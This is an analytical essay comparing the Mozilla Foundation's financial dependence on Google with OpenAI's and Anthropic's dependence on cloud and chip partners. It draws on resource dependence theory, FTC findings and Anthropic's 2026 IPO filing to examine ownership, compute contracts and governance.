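In June 2026, the Foundation transferred its companies and trademarks to a new charity, Mozilla.org. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the change, describes the charity as overseeing strategy, investments and the brand for the whole group. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* compares the charity's role to that of a "strategic endowment".

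Mozilla explains that the Foundation still has ultimate control because it appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors. Mozilla.org gives the Foundation an annual grant for its running costs. Mozilla.org now owns the trademarks, so the Corporation presumably pays it the licence fee. Google's money therefore passes through one more organisation before it reaches the Foundation.

The change could improve oversight. Mozilla.org's main job is to manage the companies, so its directors can give the Corporation more attention than the board of a grant-making charity could. The change also makes the Foundation's position more awkward, because it appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and now relies on that board for its grant.

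Mozilla's organizations still share leaders. Five of Mozilla.org's nine directors were on the Foundation's board in 2024. Surman sits on the boards of both the Corporation, which he helps run, and the Foundation, the charity that owns it. He also leads the Foundation and, as president of Mozilla.org, helps choose most of the Foundation's directors.

Mozilla promises that it "will always remain non-profit owned and controlled". The directors kept that promise when they moved the Corporation's shares to a different charity, but the move also showed how much they can change without needing approval from any user, volunteer or donor.

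### Why a payer can have power without votes

Sociologists have a name for the influence that comes from supplying what an organisation needs. Resource dependence theory starts from *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), in which Richard Emerson treated power as the other side of dependence:

power of Google over Mozilla = dependence of Mozilla on Google

In Emerson's account, one party depends more on another the more it wants what the other supplies and the less easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Each party depends on the other, so it matters which one needs the other more. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to companies, charities and public bodies, and set out three conditions that determine how dependent an organisation is.

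| Condition | Meaning | Mozilla and Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | How large a share of its resources the organisation gets from the supplier, and whether it could function without them | 71% of total income in 2024; reserves for about three years |
| Alternatives | Whether anyone else could supply the same resource | Only Microsoft could plausibly pay on a similar scale |
| Discretion | How freely the supplier can decide who gets the resource and on what terms | Bound by the contract while it lasts, and largely free at renewal |

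Mozilla's position is weak on all three, though its savings give it time and, under their contract, Google can't withhold payment just because it dislikes something Mozilla does. The one-year limit in the 2025 antitrust ruling may make the contract's protection end sooner.

Google needs Mozilla much less. Losing Firefox would cost Google some money, but losing Google could end Firefox.

A dominant payer does not always get its way. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that an organisation is more likely to comply if the payer makes a demand, can check whether it was met, and asks for nothing that would alienate others the organisation needs. This helps explain why Firefox could block trackers and keep supporting powerful ad blockers. There is no evidence that Google demanded otherwise, and giving in to such a demand would have driven away the users whose searches Google was paying for.

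Pfeffer and Salancik's theory fits Mozilla's record best where the payment was at stake. Mozilla chose the default search engine partly for the money, and asked the court not to ban the payments. The theory also expects organisations to try to reduce their dependence by finding other suppliers, entering new businesses, building reserves or turning to governments and courts for help, all of which Mozilla has tried.

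But the theory is hard to prove wrong. If Mozilla does what Google wants, that looks like evidence of Google's power, and if it doesn't, Google may not have asked. The theory is more useful for identifying which decisions deserve suspicion than for showing what caused them.

### What research on foundation-owned companies adds

Most research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest businesses, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations did at least as well as the others. Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody at the top gets rich if profits rise.

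Thomsen and colleagues later reported in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies in Denmark change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Christa Børsting and Thomsen, in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), also found that foundation-owned companies have better reputations, pay their workers more and offer more stable jobs.

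Selection may explain some of this. Founders tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already successful, so the foundations began with better companies than average. Still, Mozilla resembles the Danish companies in having a stable owner, no debt and, until recently, long-serving leaders. Its repeated layoffs do not fit the finding about stable jobs.

Mozilla also differs from them in ways that weaken the comparison:

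- **Outside investors.** Many of the large Danish companies have other shareholders and a stock market listing. Analysts follow them, and a falling share price warns the foundation that something is wrong. Mozilla has neither.
- **Supervision.** A Danish government agency oversees foundations that own businesses, under a law written for them. California's attorney general supervises charities of every kind.
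- **Purpose.** Many Danish foundations exist partly to keep the company going. The Corporation exists to advance the Foundation's aims for the internet, so its survival is not enough to show that the structure has worked.

There are few closer comparisons because US law has generally barred private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares since 1969. The Foundation could own all of the Corporation because it counts as a public charity. When the tax authorities questioned that status between 2007 and 2011, the Foundation therefore risked more than the small direct tax. If it had lost the status, it might have had to sell most of the Corporation, unless it could show that making a browser was closely enough related to its charitable purpose.

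*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, found that Danish foundation-owned companies with more "managerial distance", meaning separation between the foundation's board and the company's management, performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that a separate board behaves more like a real owner, judging the company's results instead of defending its own decisions. Mozilla had very little of this distance for most of its history, and it still has less than it could because Surman holds several positions.

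More distance between the foundation and the corporation would not have solved Mozilla's dependence on Google's money. Carlsberg sells beer in many countries and Novo Nordisk sells medicines to many health systems, so their foundations' dividends do not depend on one competitor's decision to renew a contract. The Danish studies compared types of owner but did not test what happens when a single customer supplies most of a company's income.

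## On what terms do OpenAI and Anthropic depend on large partners?

The AI labs OpenAI and Anthropic depend on large technology companies mainly for the computing power to train and run their models. Unlike Mozilla, which receives money from Google, the labs pay their most important partners. Those partners, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have also invested billions of dollars in the labs. They sell the labs' models to their own customers and also build competing models.

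Anthropic published many of its contract terms in a filing when it prepared to list its shares in autumn 2026. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders know its terms mostly from regulators and from the companies it deals with.

### How an investment comes back as cloud spending

Few companies own enough specialised chips to train a leading model, so the labs rent them from cloud companies, which run large data centres for other businesses. A cloud company can therefore invest in a lab and get much of the money back as sales.

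Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to spend $4 billion of that on the company's servers. If running the servers costs $2.4 billion, the cloud company has paid out $7.4 billion and received $4 billion. It has spent $3.4 billion on shares priced at $5 billion, and it can report $4 billion in revenue. More generally, if a fraction *c* of an investment *I* comes back as cloud spending, and each dollar of that spending costs the cloud company *m* dollars to serve,

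net outlay = *I* × (1 − *c*(1 − *m*))

The more money comes back, and the more profitable the cloud business is, the less the shares really cost.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), uses the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which a cloud company invests in an AI lab and the lab spends much of the money on that company's cloud services. One cloud company listed the lab's large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. According to another document, the cloud company had little to lose, because it could resell the servers or use them itself if the lab ran out of money. At least one company had said publicly that it kept its investments separate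 from its cloud contracts, but the staff found documents suggesting that several companies linked the two.

The lab gets servers, and the cloud company can still lose money on its investment. But part of the cloud company's sales growth comes from the lab spending that investment on those servers.

Anthropic rents chips from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years.

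The labs have now promised to spend far more than their partners have invested. The FTC reported that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion of investment. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion and Anthropic had committed at least $110 billion. Anthropic will have to get most of that $110 billion from customers or other investors.

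### What the FTC found in the early contracts

According to public reports collected by FTC staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2024, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI had committed to spend "billions" on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's.

The companies supplied information only up to September 2024. The staff removed names and other details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a term belonged to.

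The cloud companies held large stakes in the labs or rights to their profits, and more than one also took a share of its lab's revenue. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Still, at least one lab had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let its partner's executives consult or advise.

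Some contracts also limited how a lab could sell its models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on the partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. One cloud company asked for equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and salespeople's pay.

The cloud companies learned a lot about their future competitors. At least one could see its lab's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. More than one had access to some of its lab's core technology, sometimes with the right to sell products based on it. Another planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

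In return, the labs got engineers, technical support and cheap compute. Some of their discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, although the staff did not know what other big customers had negotiated privately. A lab that left would presumably lose its discount and might have to adapt its software to different chips. The staff warned that technical barriers and spending commitments could make it harder to change suppliers.

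The staff did not judge whether any of these terms broke the law. Two FTC commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the decision to publish (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The report appeared three days before a change of US president, and that August the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

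### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies reaffirmed this arrangement in 2023. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone, and in 2020 said it was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. For more than three years, one director sat on both companies' boards. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board but gave up that seat in 2024, amid scrutiny from competition regulators.

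Microsoft has committed $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June 2026, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. (The FTC's slightly higher figure includes $750 million that press reports added for October 2024.)

Unlike the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation shares ownership of its company with outside investors, including Microsoft. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that month that its investment had returned about ten times what it put in.

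OpenAI and Microsoft have since loosened their partnership. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership with Amazon. In April, it agreed with Microsoft to revise the exclusivity terms so that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other companies' platforms. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the two companies had revised their agreement again and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models. This closely resembles the April change and may be the same one.

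Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in total by then. This sum includes Microsoft's share of returns as an investor and payments for cloud services, and investors would like to know how much comes from each. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June.

The payments are growing quickly. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet the $250 billion commitment, even if all of the money counted towards it.

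Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. 陆 estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. The estimate assumes that this revenue totaled roughly $34 billion, a figure Microsoft did not publish. Losing OpenAI would badly hurt Microsoft's AI business, though the company would survive.

Microsoft has also prepared to manage without OpenAI. In 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, compute and data. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, for coding, image editing, speech and other tasks, and Nadella has said it is speeding up its model development. Microsoft has invested in two of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic and Mistral.

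### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI has signed contracts for about $730 billion of compute, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The total counts every contract at its face value, and some of those values are maximums, so OpenAI may spend less.

Oracle has the largest contract with OpenAI, worth about $300 billion, through the Stargate data centre project. Microsoft has the second largest, at $250 billion. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, of which $110 billion is Anthropic's and about $138 billion is OpenAI's. On these figures, Oracle accounts for 41% of OpenAI's contracted compute, Microsoft for 34% and Amazon for 19%.

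In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times Microsoft's total commitment. Amazon also develops its own models, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that no single model will dominate.

OpenAI has gone from one cloud provider to several in less than two years. It is harder to tell how easily it could leave any of them, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. The suppliers also run a risk because the sums are so large. Oracle, for example, has to build data centres for a customer that must keep growing to pay for them.

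### Who owns and controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing its shares, divides control among several groups:

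- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally appoint and remove a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
- Members of the public who buy Class A shares have one vote for each share.
- Partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them.

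*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. But neither the trust nor the founders need the partners' consent to run the company.

Before the listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported. The shares went on sale at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. At that price Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion. (Rijo had reported in October that Amazon had capped its stake at 12%. The cap may exclude some kinds of shares, or Amazon and Anthropic may have changed it.)

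Class N shares carry no vote while a partner such as Amazon holds them, but they generally become voting shares when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The conversion matters little as long as the founders hold a majority of the votes.

Google and Amazon can influence Anthropic through the conditions on their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reported, and it has an option to buy another $10 billion of shares. Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Amazon's total had reached $18 billion by October, which suggests that about $5 billion of the conditional money had arrived by then. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's conditional funding.

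These conditions reward Anthropic for increasing its sales and using more of its partners' chips. If a lab with a public mission wanted to slow down, for instance to test a model for longer, it could lose funding it had planned on. Anthropic is not known to have changed a decision for this reason.

Several suppliers bought more shares when Anthropic went public. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion by selling Class N shares to seven companies. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out compute, so Anthropic will probably spend some of the $26 billion buying from them.

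Amazon, which did not take part, had already booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In the second quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion in non-operating income, mainly from the same investment. These paper gains rise and fall with Anthropic's value, so Amazon has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even though the two companies' models compete.

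### Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, in an amended filing on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic will pay this over about two decades. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. It excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

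The commitments include minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out as follows:

| Cloud company | Minimum payment | Part of the $895.4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | 14% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 5% |

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the compute, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. AIStockWire reports that it can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Otherwise it has to keep paying, even if demand for Claude falls or another supplier offers a better price.

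A lab without long contracts pays more for compute and may not get the chips at all. Anthropic had run short of compute and spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. This was the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that growth slowed at the same time. Slower growth is a risk for a lab with long contracts, because it has to keep growing to afford them.

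So far Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its bills. Compute and infrastructure cost it about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and the share sales brought in about $118 billion more before fees. Together these would cover a little over a quarter of its commitments.

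According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic rents capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centre complex for up to $45 billion, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. This gives Anthropic flexibility, but it also means that SpaceX, whose AI business makes the competing model Grok, could withdraw the capacity within three months.

Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. Its models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's chips and NVIDIA's, so it already has software for all three. But Anthropic helps Amazon design future Trainium chips, which probably makes those chips a better fit for Claude and makes Amazon harder to replace.

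Counting contracts by cloud company understates Anthropic's reliance on Google's technology. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic would be using Google's chips but paying rent to the leasing company.

Even after the listing, outsiders have only a partial view of these relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties to suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four cases: Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data centre company Nscale. The prospectus does not name the cloud company Akamai, for example, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it.

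### Customers who come through the cloud companies

Anthropic also depends on cloud companies to reach customers. A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company's marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, alongside the other services it rents there. Marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

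Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces differ from Google's payments to Mozilla because thousands of businesses decide whether to buy Claude. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. If one marketplace dropped Claude, many of them could buy it elsewhere. Some would not, because they already had a contract with that cloud company and could switch to another model in its catalogue, perhaps the company's own.

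Microsoft plays a similar role for OpenAI. It sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure and has built them into its own products. Since the 2026 changes, OpenAI has also been free to reach customers through Microsoft's competitors.

### The terms side by side

The partnerships have become less exclusive since the FTC's report in January 2025, when Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have each now invested in both labs and sell computing power to them. A cloud company with stakes in two competing labs loses less if one fails, but it also has less reason to save either.

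The table compares the main partnerships to Google's deal with Mozilla. The shares of compute use AIStockWire's totals for both labs so that the rows are comparable. AIStockWire's total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is smaller than the one in Anthropic's filing, so each supplier's share is larger here than in the table above.

| Partner and recipient | What the partner supplies | Equity | Competing product | Exclusivity | How the deal can end | Share of income or compute |
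| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Mozilla | Money | None | Chrome | Court barred exclusive deals in 2025 | Either side can decline to renew | 71% of income in 2024 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Money, compute, customers | Yes | Its own models | Only cloud provider from 2019; terms since loosened | Not disclosed | 34% of compute |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Compute | None known | None | Not the only cloud provider | Not disclosed | 41% of compute |
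| Amazon and OpenAI | Money, compute | Yes | Its own models | Not the only cloud provider | Not disclosed | 19% of compute |
| Google and Anthropic | Money, compute, customers | About 13.7%, without votes | Gemini | Not the only cloud provider | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach | 18% of compute |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Money, compute, customers | About 14.7%, without votes | Its own models | Not the only cloud provider | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach | 16% of compute |
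| Microsoft and Anthropic | Money, compute, customers | Yes, without votes | Its own models | Not the only cloud provider | As above, or for capacity not delivered | 7% of compute |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Compute | None known | Grok | Not the only cloud provider | Either side, with 90 days' notice | Up to 7% of compute |

The percentages measure what the labs have agreed to buy over many years, not what they use today. A supplier with a small share of the long-term total may still run much of a lab's work this year, and replacing that capacity at short notice would be expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

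## How far does Mozilla's experience apply to AI labs?

Mozilla's experience is a useful warning that a charity or trust can control every vote in a company and still be unable to supply the money or computing power the company needs. In court, Anthropic has also defended its investments from Google, much as Mozilla defended its payments from Google. But Mozilla is a poor guide to what would happen if a lab lost its main partner, because the lab would probably run short of computing power long before money.

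### Who has compared them

Few people seem to have compared Mozilla with the AI labs in print, and most of those who have discussed who controls a company rather than who pays for it.

Mozilla's leaders took an interest when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. *This is the real lesson to take away from the OpenAI debacle*, written from inside Mozilla and published in Fast Company Middle East, argued that OpenAI's founders had tried and failed to build a public institution. It rejected the conclusion that non-profits can't be trusted to build important technology, citing Wikipedia, Linux and Mozilla as counterexamples.

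Mozilla is a weaker counterexample than the article suggests. It kept a browser out of private hands for two decades, but a competitor provided most of the money, which the article does not mention.

A few weeks after the crisis at OpenAI, Fortune (2023) found Mozilla's new directors strikingly different from OpenAI's. Mozilla had picked its new directors for their knowledge of AI and their work with the people it would affect.

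In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation saw OpenAI's move towards for-profit status as an example of large technology companies and investors overtaking a public mission, according to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024). Mozilla's own difficulty, though, came from a customer, not an investor.

By January 2026 Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, was calling for a "rebel alliance" of start-ups and developers to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic. Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026) compared the $35 million behind Mozilla Ventures with the more than $60 billion OpenAI had raised and the more than $30 billion Anthropic had. (The two sides are not strangers. Anthropic's share-sale filing includes a case-study image for Mozilla, Rijo noticed.)

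Mooney, writing for the advocacy group Alliance for Justice, compared OpenAI and Mozilla by legal form, listing both as charities paired with companies.

The most useful analysis is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, although it does not discuss Mozilla. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the way market pressure wears down a company's social commitments. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who also own a share of its future profits.

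### Could an owner say no?

Although the Mozilla Foundation could dismiss the Corporation's entire board, it had no way to make another company pay for Firefox's searches. An AI lab's owner could likewise control the lab's board and still depend on a dominant supplier.

In 2023, OpenAI's board used its full legal authority over the company to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. After the dismissal, Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom threatened to leave, and took a central part in the talks to bring Altman back. The board agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

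Microsoft is not known to have threatened that, and the employees may have mattered more. Many of them owned shares, and OpenAI's valuation was rising from $29 billion to $80 billion, so they had good reason to be angry with the board regardless of who supplied the servers. Microsoft made their threat to leave believable by offering them jobs.

Anthropic refused to let the US military, a very powerful customer, use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the label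 in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Refusing the Pentagon was costly for Anthropic, but the Pentagon was never its main source of revenue, most of which came from businesses. Mozilla turned Google down in 2014, when Yahoo had offered more. Both organisations could afford to refuse because they had other income. We can't infer from either case what a lab would do if refusing meant losing most of its computing power.

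The owner may also not want to refuse. Mozilla's directors may have believed that Google was the best search engine for their users, and a lab's directors may believe that more computing power serves their mission. Outsiders can't tell whether an owner agrees or is unable to refuse.

### Influence without orders

A partner may influence a company without giving orders if the company's managers avoid anything that might endanger the contract. The best example from Mozilla's history is its habit of complaining to Google in private. In an AI lab, such caution would be even harder to detect because it would mostly consist of products not launched and criticisms not published.

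The American Economic Liberties Project pointed to one possible case in August 2026, when it noted that Anthropic had retreated from competing for consumers while committing $200 billion to Google's cloud services and chips. The retreat suited Google, whose chatbot, Gemini, was growing quickly with consumers at the time.

Anthropic had a simpler reason to concentrate on businesses. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use. Google wants those customers too, so Anthropic was still competing with it. Google's influence is plausible, but no known document or witness connects Anthropic's choice with its Google contracts.

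Anthropic's managers know the risks. In the filing, the company described its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". It warned that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Knowing this could make the managers careful.

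But Anthropic published these warnings about its most important partners. US securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose serious risks, even if its partners object. The Mozilla Corporation has no outside shareholders and has never had to publish anything so detailed about Google. A stock market listing may therefore help a mission-bound firm by forcing it to disclose risks it would otherwise be too cautious to publish.

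Like resource dependence theory, this idea can explain almost anything a firm does. One test is whether a firm's behaviour changes when its contract does. Mozilla did not become noticeably harsher towards Google when Yahoo was paying to be Firefox's default search engine in the US, which counts against the idea. OpenAI could provide another test now that Microsoft has loosened its exclusive rights, although OpenAI still rents many servers from Microsoft.

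### Anthropic's defence of Google's investments

A dependent firm may defend its partner before regulators and courts. Anthropic did this in the same case as Mozilla, before the same judge.

In November 2024 the US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies and banning it from making new ones. The department saw these companies as possible competitors to Google's search engine and feared that Google would use its investments to entrench its monopoly.

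Anthropic asked to give evidence against the proposal. It argued that a rushed sale of Google's stake could lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to raise money, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. It said such a sale would benefit larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reported that the government did not object to Anthropic filing a brief, but opposed its request to submit written testimony from co-founder Tom Brown.

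In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its AI investments. It said it had found evidence that a ban could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). The department still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it wanted Google to give advance notice of AI deals instead.

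Anthropic opposed that as well. In April, Judge Mehta denied its request to provide input (Perlman (2025), in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*), but in May it filed a brief with two technology industry groups. The brief called advance notice a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies. Anthropic argued that without Google's partnerships, only the largest technology companies, "including Google itself", would lead in AI (Godoy (2025), in *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

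This closely resembles Mozilla's argument that restricting Google would end up helping Google. Anthropic's second intervention is harder to explain as self-defence than its first. A forced sale could have damaged Anthropic directly, whereas a notice rule would have let Google keep its stake and keep investing, subject to review.

Still, a company that defends its own funding may not be doing so to help its funder, and its argument may be correct. The Justice Department, which had no stake in Anthropic, came to accept part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic also had a more convincing case for needing Google's money in early 2025 than it would have now, after a public offering that raised more than $90 billion.

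The Federal Trade Commission's report on cloud partnerships provides less evidence, because it leaves out names and outsiders can't tell whether either lab defended its partners.

### Are the other suppliers good enough?

Mozilla's experience with Yahoo and Bing suggests that a second partner is only useful if its product is good enough.

This applies less directly to computing power. Firefox users could see which search engine they were getting, and many changed it. Someone using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cannot see whether it runs on Amazon or Google chips, and has no reason to care as long as the answers are good and fast. If another supplier's chips are slower, the lab can partly compensate by renting more.

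Anthropic has built software to make its suppliers interchangeable. The software assigns each job to Amazon, Google, NVIDIA or AMD chips, according to Forlini. The company says this took years of significant investment, so a lab that has always used one kind of chip could not easily copy it when a contract went wrong.

The supplier must also have enough chips. Forlini puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. That is about as much as Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and much more than the $45 billion reported for the Colossus data centres alone. Anthropic has therefore reduced its reliance on three competitors partly by renting from SpaceX, which is also a competitor.

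Anthropic's other answer is a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside companies find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside. Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, before interest. The programme gives Anthropic more control over its servers, but the company still depends on Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems built on Google's chips and supplied through Broadcom.

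### Differences between Mozilla and the labs

The table sets out the main differences and how each affects a lab's independence.

| | Mozilla | OpenAI and Anthropic | Effect on a lab's independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's stake | Google owns no shares | Partners own large stakes | Mixed: safer funding, more pressure for profit |
| What the partner supplies | Income | Mainly computing power, which the lab buys | Mixed: the lab is a valued customer, but savings cannot instantly replace chips |
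| Yearly spending | About $0.6 billion | Tens of billions | Weaker: donations cannot cover it |
| Demand | Firefox was losing users | Revenue is growing, and partners earn from it | Stronger while growth lasts |
| Cost of delay | A gradual loss of users | Falling behind in a race | Weaker |

Google would lose some search traffic if Firefox closed, but it would not lose an investment. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would lose shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars between them, so they have a strong reason to keep supplying it. Owning shares also changes what they want from Anthropic. As *Amoral Drift* points out, a supplier that earns only fees prefers a steady customer that takes few risks and can always pay, whereas one that also owns shares gains from bold and profitable decisions. Most of the partners' shares in Anthropic carry no votes, which limits their power to press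 for such decisions, but they would still profit from them.

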